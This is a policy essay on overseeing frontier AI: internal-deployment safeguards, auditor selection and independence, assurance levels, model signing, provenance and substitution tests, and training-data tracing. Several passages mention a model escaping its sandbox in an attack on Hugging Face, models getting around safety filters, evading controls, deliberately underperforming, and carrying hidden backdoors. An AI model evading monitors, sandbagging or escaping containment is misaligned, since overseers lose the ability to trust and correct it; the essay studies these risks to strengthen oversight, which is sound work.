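OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains models at the research stage without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has got online. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

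Those are sensible measures against another escape, but a fast stop depends on a person or monitoring software recognising the problem. OpenAI had weeks of warning before the attack on Hugging Face and didn't act on it.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working towards that standard.

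Monitoring can find problems once employees start using a model, such as the attempts to get around safety filters that Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.1. A rate below 0.01% could still mean almost 100 cases per million outputs, and it excludes anything the monitors missed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had also delayed pretraining on a recent model to improve security.

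Companies have started to publish more about how their models fail. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing unintended model behavior, along with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, note that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. The reports are useful, but if a company publishes few of them, outsiders can't tell whether it has few incidents or discloses few.

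### Proposals between exemption and full review

Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses inside a company as well as public releases. Several approaches can do that without treating every internal model like a product.

Anthropic's framework would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover every model they offer to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" models they use internally. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models and publish a review. Developers would also have to report the theft of model weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

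This would tell the public much more than California's confidential summaries do. But the framework doesn't define "substantially riskier", so the developer would have to decide which internal models qualify until the evaluator challenged its decision. A company could also start using a model just after one report and replace it before the next one six months later.

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm even if it never reaches outside users. Auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, and could ask to see how it allocates its computing power. This would make an important internal model harder to overlook, because auditors could see that a large share of the company's chips was running something they hadn't heard about. They would also review major changes and serious incidents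 when they happen. However, outsiders would need access to some of the company's most sensitive information, and few auditors can do the work yet.

The two proposals complement each other fairly well. Regular public reports give outsiders information, and an audit of the organisation can check whether the reports leave anything out. Neither would necessarily stop a company from using a dangerous model before anyone had examined it.

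*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period before internal use. A developer would file a fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then wait before using the model for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. It would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, and the auditor could allow an exception in an emergency. A 10-day wait would take up about a sixth of Model A's two months, and a 90-day wait would outlast them. The main weakness is that waiting doesn't guarantee good tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began during the kind of work the rule would still allow.

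Brinton would go further and let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research, so that outsiders could see what the companies were working with. But a company that wanted to use a dangerous model it had built for research would then have a reason to release it early, which could be worse than keeping it internal.

### What a proportionate check would contain

A sensible check would depend on what the model can do and what the company lets it access. Pistillo notes that a system for automating AI research may need access to computing power, the company's code and even its safety and oversight mechanisms. A model with that much access should get more scrutiny than the same model answering questions in a chat window.

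For Model A, the check could start during training. The developer would keep the model in a closed environment, test whether the barriers hold, and make someone responsible for following up on warnings. The same precautions should apply during safety tests, especially tests of hacking.

Before ordinary employees get access, the company would run a short set of tests for hacking, sabotage and the ability to speed up AI research. It would also check that the company's security is good enough for a model this capable, record exactly which version it tested, and have a named manager approve the result. It could postpone most tests of misuse by the public. For a model no more capable than one already in use, comparing it with the older model might be enough.

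The rules should tighten when the company wants Model A to work with little supervision, connect to the internet, or help build its successor. An outside evaluator should examine the model before the work starts, and the state should receive a summary at that time rather than at the end of the quarter. Model A should not be able to change the systems that monitor it. If the company finds the model evading its controls, it should reduce the model's access until it understands why.

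The same stricter check should apply if the company decides never to release Model A. Otherwise, a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release could get less outside scrutiny than one it considers safe.

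## Choosing the auditor and agreeing on access

Once the maker of Model A knows that its model needs checking, it has to decide who will check it and how much access to give them. The law leaves it a lot of freedom. The EU's Code of Practice normally calls for external evaluators but doesn't assign them, and the companies that promised the White House they would hire an external auditor will choose their own.

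### A government institute, a private evaluator or a certification company

A government institute is the best choice when the answer depends on classified knowledge, such as which steps defeat most attempts to make a nerve agent. Britain's institute, AISI, also has more than 100 technical employees and £66 million a year, compared with 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, according to Brundage and colleagues. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

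CAISI is much smaller. In the 2026 fiscal year it had about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. IFP is campaigning for a bigger CAISI, but Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who works on AI legislation, arrived at a similar figure of close to $100 million (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. In June, a House committee passed a bill that would write CAISI into law and allow it $20 million (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

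CAISI has problems besides money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) urged the White House to allow the research to be published. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing. CAISI can still give a developer private feedback, but Model A's customers would learn nothing from it.

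Transformer also notes that recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if an agency can't publish its findings, others may not be able to mention them either.

Private evaluators can pay better than governments and usually hire faster. Many specialise. Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Transluce studies what happens inside a model. Politicians have less influence over private evaluators, but these evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field, including the government institutes, has only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, so the evaluator that Model A's developer wants may be busy.

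A large certification company such as Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on 22 billion products a year, can spread the cost of laboratories and trained staff across thousands of customers, which makes it cheap and consistent. Certifiers are much less useful when there is no agreed standard for a product to meet, and frontier models still have none.

For Model A, a combination makes more sense than any one of these. A private auditor could lead the work and take responsibility for its conclusions, bring in specialists for biology and information security, and leave the classified questions to an institute. Governments already use private expertise in a similar way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI produced with the renamed American centre.

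Anthropic goes further and proposes building up a government agency that could eventually replace private evaluators. That may suit a country with an institute like Britain's, but an agency with $15 million could not replace them.

### What existing certificates attest

A customer who asks whether Model A's maker is "ISO certified" usually means ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. To be certified, a company must set policies for AI, make named people responsible for them, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier then checks that it does so within a stated scope.

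The standard covers this management system and sets no limit on what a model can do. In principle, Model A's maker could hold a valid certificate and release a model that is very good at breaking into networks, as long as the company had followed its procedure for assessing that risk. The certificate may also be older than the model, since certificates of this kind normally last three years, with yearly checks.

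ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to recognise, and buyers can then tell competent certifiers from firms that sell certificates without a proper audit. Meeting the standard doesn't qualify a certifier to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

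Some developers also have conventional security credentials, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. These matter because an intruder in the company's network may reach the model's weights. But Brundage and colleagues consider outside checks of AI-specific security, such as the protection of weights, far less developed than ordinary security auditing.

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is closer to a product standard. It is meant for AI agents that businesses buy, and insurers can offer better terms for products it certifies. A company that builds a customer-service agent on Model A might earn this certificate even if no one has audited Model A. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the company behind AIUC-1, argue that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

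### What the auditor needs to see

An outsider can't learn from any certificate how dangerous Model A is, so its developer still has to give an auditor access to the model and its records. Each kind of access reveals different problems.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | What may go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, with safeguards on | Try the product as customers will get it | Safeguards that fail in ordinary use |
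| Version without safeguards | Measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Dangerous capabilities hidden behind refusals |
| Weights and internal activity | Train the model further and look for signs that it is holding back | Capabilities that a little extra training would bring out, and deliberate underperformance |
| Training records, including logs, data samples and computer use | Compare the company's account with what its machines did | Favourable results picked from many runs, and models nobody mentioned |
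| Staff interviews and decision records | Learn how people made decisions in practice | Policies that exist only on paper, and pressure to sign off early |

With "black-box" access, auditors see only what goes into the model and what comes out. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the model's written reasoning or the probability it gives each possible next word. With "white-box" access, they can examine the weights and everything the model computes. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access, and hardly any had seen training data.

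Even black-box testing often goes wrong for practical reasons. A developer may limit the number of questions an auditor can send per minute, or update the model halfway through the test. An overloaded service may switch to a weaker version without notice, and an auditor who can't detect the switch will underestimate the model's capabilities.

Developers have good reasons to be careful. Someone could steal trade secrets from an auditor's laptop, and export controls may stop foreign staff from seeing some material. Merging companies use a fairly simple solution, a "clean team" whose members see confidential documents but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An auditor could likewise read sensitive files on the developer's premises, or divide them among several people so that nobody sees everything.

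The auditor also needs to keep its tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that runs a test inside a sealed part of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's material. So far they have used it only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problem, even if one had three weeks with a chat interface and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels to make such differences in time and access visible. A high level means that an auditor can be very confident in its conclusions, not that the model is safe, since the auditor could be very confident that the company's safeguards are terrible.

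| Level | Typical length | Main access | Example of what the auditor could conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
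| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | The company kept an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

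Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are loose guesses. By their estimates, a level 2 audit would cost Model A's maker about 0.05% of its yearly revenue. CAISI's entire 2026 budget would have paid for 15 such audits.

At level 1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. It can catch glaring gaps in the safeguards and dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests. It will probably miss capabilities that take skill to bring out, and it is unlikely to detect deliberate concealment. At level 2, the auditor relies mostly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the tested model is the one on sale, which makes carelessness and cherry-picked results much harder to hide. However, it only samples the company's records and could miss a hidden model or a well-planned fraud.

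Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matched the best existing practice and evaluators had already done it. They want level 2 soon for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year have built a system within three months of the state of the art, because a mistake about the strongest models would do more harm, which justifies paying for more certainty. In January they thought level 2 would become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

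The case for level 1 is that it is feasible, not that it is enough. Some other professions wouldn't call such a short review an audit at all, as Brundage and colleagues concede. Several of them also work for organisations that would do the auditing, such as METR. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but someone with no stake in the market should set the final requirements.

For Model A, level 2 looks like the right aim, because a level 1 audit of the public product would reveal very little about the two months of internal use.

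Levels 3 and 4 could not be achieved in January 2026, mainly because an auditor would have to know that it had seen everything. Compute accounting partly addresses this by checking a company's list of projects against the work its chips could have done. Suppose Model A's developer owns 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 per second, so the 2 × 10^26 operations needed to train Model A would occupy all of them for 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. If the company's records account for only 250 days of the past year, the other 115 would be enough to train about two more models of the same size.

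This method can expose a large secret training run, but not an employee who carries the weights out on a USB stick or an engineer who switches off a filter, because neither uses a noticeable amount of computing power. Auditors would therefore also need to monitor companies constantly, and companies would have to accept monitoring devices next to their most valuable secrets. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but the calculations are still too slow for frontier systems. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if serious investment began quickly.

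### Keeping the auditor independent

Deep access achieves little if the auditor is afraid to report what it finds. Evaluators currently rely on donations and on payments from developers. Illinois will forbid payment that depends on the findings, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But an auditor that wants next year's contract, or access to next year's model, still has a reason to be lenient.

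Accountants have long known this problem. Before the Enron scandal, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company and $27 million from advising it. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist in frontier AI would struggle to meet either limit. If it had six clients paying equal fees, each would provide almost 17% of its income. It would need at least eleven clients to get them all below 10%, and there may not be that many suitable developers.

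Pooled funding would weaken the link between auditor and client. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a regulator or an industry body would pay the auditors from it. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on which arrangement works best and don't choose one, although they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

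Pooling the money doesn't stop a company from looking for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators, for instance on the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random when the stakes are high. This is a good idea, and more credible because Anthropic would lose the ability to choose its own evaluator. But it needs a decent number of qualified evaluators. If only two can test for biological weapons, choosing between them at random won't change much, and one of them may have a conflict of interest.

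Conflicts of interest are common because many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them and still own shares. Other professions require a cooling-off period before someone can audit a former employer. A strict version of this rule could exclude much of the talent in AI, so Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under supervision if they disclose their interests.

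Auditors most often lose independence over what they can publish. Anthropic's policy proposal would let evaluators publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. But "confidential" can cover a lot, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's October review showed. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors, put its objections on record and send disputes over redactions to arbitration. The company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair.

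Someone must also check the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms' work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI that could accredit auditors, repeat some of their audits and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It would pay its staff more than a government does, and several governments would appoint its board. Expectations should be modest, because the accounting board's inspectors keep finding auditors who treat audits as checklists and miss larger problems.

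*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of a US bill from Representative Obernolte's office, could create part of this system. It includes a section on audits by "independent verification organizations", which Transformer reports CAISI would license. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. By mid-2026 the draft had little chance of passing in that Congress, mainly because it would also have overridden state laws.

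### The warning from the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator leaves too much of the checking to the manufacturer. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had gradually delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while working for the company. In an internal survey, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification and strengthened whistleblower protections.

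An AI developer that tests its own model and decides whether the results are good enough has even more freedom than Boeing had, because Boeing worked under detailed public standards.

The usual reply is that governments delegate because they lack the staff. An agency that checked everything itself would either delay every release or approve models it didn't understand. Brundage and colleagues therefore see the crashes as support for their plan to have public bodies supervise private auditors.

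The reply is partly convincing. An outside firm is safer than an employee whose manager wants the aircraft sold, although a firm that depends on one large client may face similar pressure. Supervising auditors also takes expertise, because a regulator that can't follow the technical argument will end up approving whatever the auditor sends it. Hiring private auditors therefore reduces the number of specialists a government needs, but it still needs some. CAISI would probably need much more money to license auditors and check their work.

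### Terms to settle before testing starts

Laws and oversight boards will take years, but Model A's developer can put much of this protection into a contract now. The contract should cover at least these points:

- Version: the developer identifies the exact model it will release and reports any change during or after the audit.
- Access: the auditor gets every kind of access in the table above, or the report lists what was missing and why.
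- Time: the auditor has a fixed minimum period, which starts again if the developer replaces the model with a substantially different one.
- Methods: the auditor chooses its own tests and may widen the scope if it finds something worrying.
- Test secrecy: the developer doesn't watch the tests, keep the questions or train on them.
- Security: the auditor protects the model and documents as carefully as their sensitivity requires, and accepts liability for leaks.
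- Payment: the fee doesn't depend on the findings, and the developer pays even if it cancels the release.
- Conflicts: everyone on the audit team discloses shares, past jobs and other work for the developer.
- Publication: the developer may correct errors and remove specified secrets, but it can't veto the conclusions, and an arbitrator settles disputes by a fixed date.
- Urgent findings: the auditor may go straight to the developer's board, and to the authorities if people are in danger.

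## Identifying the model and tracing its components

The contract's first term, the exact version of the model, is hard to settle because customers use Model A as part of a larger service, and a change to any part of that service can change a test result.

| Part of the service | Example of a change after the audit | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer swaps in a later snapshot | Any of the results may be out of date |
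| System prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation | Someone deletes a line about dangerous pathogens | The model answers questions it declined in the audit |
| Filters, separate programs that screen questions and answers | The developer makes them less strict to reduce complaints | More harmful answers get through |
| Tools | The model gets a web browser | It can complete tasks that it failed before |
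| Numerical precision, the number of bits that store each weight | The developer goes from 16 bits to 4 to save memory | Abilities and refusals may shift slightly |
| Serving software and its settings | The developer shortens the time the model may reason | Scores on hard problems fall |

The item in the last row can matter a great deal. For *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues bought access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from three unofficial resellers. The answers matched the model's style, but accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with almost 84% through Google's own service. They suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money.

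An audit report should therefore identify all six parts, give a version or fingerprint for each, and state the date of the test. If it identifies only the weights, a reader can't tell whether its findings apply to the product on sale.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash works as a fingerprint for a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

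A hash can show that two files are identical, but not who published them, so the developer also adds a digital signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that combines hashes and signatures. The first four steps below follow that format, and the last two show how an auditor could build on it.

1. The developer's software hashes every file in Model A, including the weights and the configuration.
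2. It puts all the hashes in one list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The auditor hashes the files it is testing, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the developer's public key.
5. The auditor writes the manifest's hash into its certificate and signs the certificate with its own key.
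6. Anyone who later receives the files can repeat the check. If even one weight has changed, the hashes won't match.

According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA's and Google's model-sharing platforms, NGC and Kaggle, have adopted the format.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. A developer can sign a model that contains a hidden backdoor, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. An attacker can also sign a tampered model under their own name, so users have to know whose signature to expect. In the version that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduced, the user enters the expected identity when checking the signature.

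Converting Model A to a lower precision also changes its hash completely, even if the model behaves almost the same, and the auditor can't tell from the hash whether the difference matters. The simplest solution is to test the converted version that customers will use.

A closed model like Model A poses a bigger problem because customers never receive the files and therefore can't carry out step 6. They have to trust that the developer's servers are running the files that the auditor checked.

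### The AI bill of materials

A signature also doesn't show what went into a model. Developers can record that in a software bill of materials (SBOM), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines as a nested inventory of the elements that make up software. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the American cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their data.

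In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI inventories. It adds to the ordinary requirements for software, which CISA and its partners updated in July. Developers usually write the inventory in one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. SPDX began as a way to track software licences and CycloneDX as a security tool, but both can now describe models and datasets. The developer guide *Minimum Elements* explains that CycloneDX can list a model and each of its training datasets as separate components.

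An auditor would look for four things in Model A's inventory:

- Base model: whether the developer started from an existing model or trained on another model's outputs. Model A could inherit a weakness that researchers have already found in its parent.
- Datasets: their names, hashes, sources and sensitivity. The auditor can use these entries as a starting point for tracing the training data.
- Code libraries: the exact versions, which the auditor can compare with public databases of security flaws.
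- Licences: whether the terms of each component allow a commercial release. A component might be free for research but not for sale.

The G7 guidance tells authors to mark a version or a model's hash as unknown if they don't have it, so the auditor knows what to ask about. But the developer writes the inventory, and nothing in it will flag a component that the developer left out, by accident or on purpose. The auditor can catch some omissions by comparing the inventory with the model's files and training logs. To find an undeclared parent model, the auditor may have to test the model itself.

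### Testing whether one model derives from another

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only a model's outputs. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually still behaves like its parent. The tester sends both models the same short, random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token, a word or part of a word. For *T* prompts, the similarity of models *f* and *g* is

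μ = (number of prompts on which *f* and *g* give the same token) / *T*

Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the tester needs a baseline. To get one, the tester measures how often the suspected child agrees with a set of control models that are definitely not its parents. The tester concludes that the suspected parent and child are related only if the child agrees with the suspected parent more often than with any control, by more than chance would explain.

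Suppose Model A agrees with a suspected parent on 45% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 38%. The gap is about 5.5 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. The test's threshold is stricter when there are more controls, because each extra comparison adds another opportunity for a false result.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. On the more varied of their two benchmarks, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of relationships found from 56% to 77%, but the share of reported relationships that were real fell from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. The controls matter even more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls on that benchmark, fewer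 than 10% of the reported relationships were real.

These error rates may not hold for a frontier model. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, and the test assumes that nobody is trying to hide the relationship between a model and its parent. A developer that wanted to hide it could train the model further until it behaved less like its parent.

An auditor with access to the weights can compare them directly, but the results can also be misleading. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared over 110 pairs of open-weight models. It found that earlier methods gave high scores to models built on the same base but were bad at distinguishing independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) used one of those methods to claim that Huawei built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5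 14B, citing a correlation of 0.927. Chen and colleagues' results don't refute that claim, but they are a reason not to rely on the correlation alone.

A dispute in South Korea shows how misleading such a number can be. The startup Upstage entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government programme for models trained from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that the head of a rival company, Sionic AI, suggested Upstage had adapted a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. He compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of scaling factors in each layer, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8%.

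Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and lists of positive numbers that vary little nearly always do. The heights of two random groups of adults would score above 0.99. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* first subtracted the average from each list of LayerNorm weights, and the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to 0.01. An unrelated Microsoft model scored 0.02 against Solar, while a fine-tuned version of GLM scored 1.00 against GLM. Sionic also pointed out that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model, too little to decide whether Solar was derived from GLM.

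Upstage's training records were better evidence. On 2 January 2026, the company publicly presented logs and checkpoints showing that its model had started from random weights and gradually improved. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the dispute ended after three days, with the accuser apologizing.

Another entrant in the programme had reused weights. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) describes an analysis that found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the image-processing parts of Naver Cloud's model and Alibaba's Qwen. Naver admitted the reuse, and *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the government disqualified the company. The licence allowed the reuse, but the programme required newly trained weights. The raw scores in the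 two cases look similar, so an auditor who finds a high score should ask for the training logs before concluding that weights were reused.

### Checking the model that customers reach

Even if the auditor knows exactly what Model A is, the service may use a different model for customers, perhaps one that costs less to run. A customer who sees only the text output will rarely notice.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often unofficial resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. These resellers sell access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't offer it. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three resellers, or 24 endpoints, by sending set questions and matching the answers against a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model, and another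 three matched the right one poorly. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

The resellers had an incentive to cheat, so these figures are weak evidence of how often developers substitute models in their own services. On endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves, the matching method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same statistical distribution, missed almost 19%.

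A provider that swaps the model for only some requests is harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text are weak at detecting this, or at detecting a lower-precision copy of the right model. Detection is harder still because honest providers also change settings that affect the text.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish a different model from a change in settings. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model and scores each of the service's answers by how unlikely that model would be to write it. A change in settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and raises an alarm if there are more than the claimed model would produce under legitimate settings.

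On 26 endpoints that served the model they advertised, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older tests detected nothing under comparable conditions. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate was as low as 33% in one set-up and zero in another, which is a serious gap because an older version is one of the most likely substitutes.

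The method also needs the model's weights, so an auditor with deep access to Model A could use it, but a customer couldn't. A regulator shouldn't punish a provider over a single alarm, because at a false alarm rate of 6.9%, checking 100 honest services would produce about seven alarms.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's requests and send only those to the real model. The auditor should therefore use ordinary customer accounts, vary the timing, and keep testing after launch.

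### Attestation by secure hardware

With secure hardware, an auditor can check which model is running instead of guessing from its output. Some processors can isolate a program so that even the computer's operating system can't read or change it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how such a processor proves what it is running, a process called remote attestation. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer's software can then check the signature and compare the hash with an approved one.

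*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies it to safety tests. The developer loads the model into the protected area, and the auditor loads the test. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. Customers can then check that the service they use runs the registered model. Unlike the hash check in step 6 above, this works without giving anyone the weights.

Everyone still has to trust the manufacturer and hope nobody has found a way to break into the chip. The list of approved hashes can also go out of date. Attestation covers only what the processor measured, so if the filters run on another machine, or the service fetches its system prompt after starting, the developer could change either without affecting the report. Signing a test result also doesn't show that the test was a good one.

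Model A is far larger than the models in Anthropic and AISI's sealed tests, so its auditor probably can't rely on attestation for the whole service. The auditor could instead hash the weights on the developer's premises, inspect the records of which files each server loads, and send a few hundred prompts a month through ordinary accounts. A developer might still evade these checks, but it would have to falsify its server records as well as fool the tests.

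## Tracing the training data

An accurate bill of materials lists the datasets used to train Model A, but not their contents. The auditor wants to know whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, whether it contains dangerous or illegal material, whether test questions leaked into it, and whether anyone tampered with it. These questions require different evidence. For example, a signed licence may establish that the developer could use a publisher's archive, but it doesn't show whether someone planted text in that archive.

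The main difficulty is scale. If the developer trained Model A on 15 billion documents, a person who read one a minute, without sleeping, would need more than 28,000 years to read them all.

### Records and samples

The auditor therefore starts with the developer's records.

| Record | What the auditor checks | What may still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Whether every dataset on it matches the files the developer used | A dataset that the developer deleted after training |
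| Licences | Whether the terms allow commercial training | A seller who didn't own the material |
| Crawl logs | When the crawler visited each site, and whether the site had opted out by then | Text copied from a site that had opted out to one that hadn't |
| Filtering logs | What the filters removed, and at what settings | Harmful material that the filters don't recognise |
| Synthetic data records | Which model wrote the data, and from what instructions | Traits that the model passes on without any visible sign |

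Auditors can find some missing datasets by comparing token counts. If the training logs show a trillion more tokens than the listed datasets contain, either the model saw some of the data more than once or a dataset is missing from the list. Crawl dates can help rule out test leaks. If the last crawl ended in March, it can't contain a test written in May.

Synthetic data is harder to trace because the auditor also has to find out what the AI model that wrote it was trained on. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones, so an auditor may have to trace data back through several generations of models.

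The auditor also needs to read a random sample of the data, which it should draw itself. If it reads *n* documents and finds no illegal ones, it can be 95% confident that illegal documents make up less than about 3/*n* of the data. After 3,000 clean documents, that limit is 0.1%. This is good enough for a common problem, such as missing licences, but weak for a rare one, because 0.1% of 15 billion documents is still 15 million. China's filing rules set numerical limits on unlawful material in such samples.

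To find rare material, the auditor has to search all the training data. Software can compare each image with lists of known child abuse images, or pick out every document that mentions certain pathogens, and people can then review what it flags. They should also read some of the documents it didn't flag, to estimate how much it misses. Post-training data deserves more attention per document than web text, because there is much less of it and it shapes the model's behaviour more directly.

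### What developers must publish

The public sees far less than this. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source or falls below the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary covers every stage of training, but not documents the model only looks up while answering.

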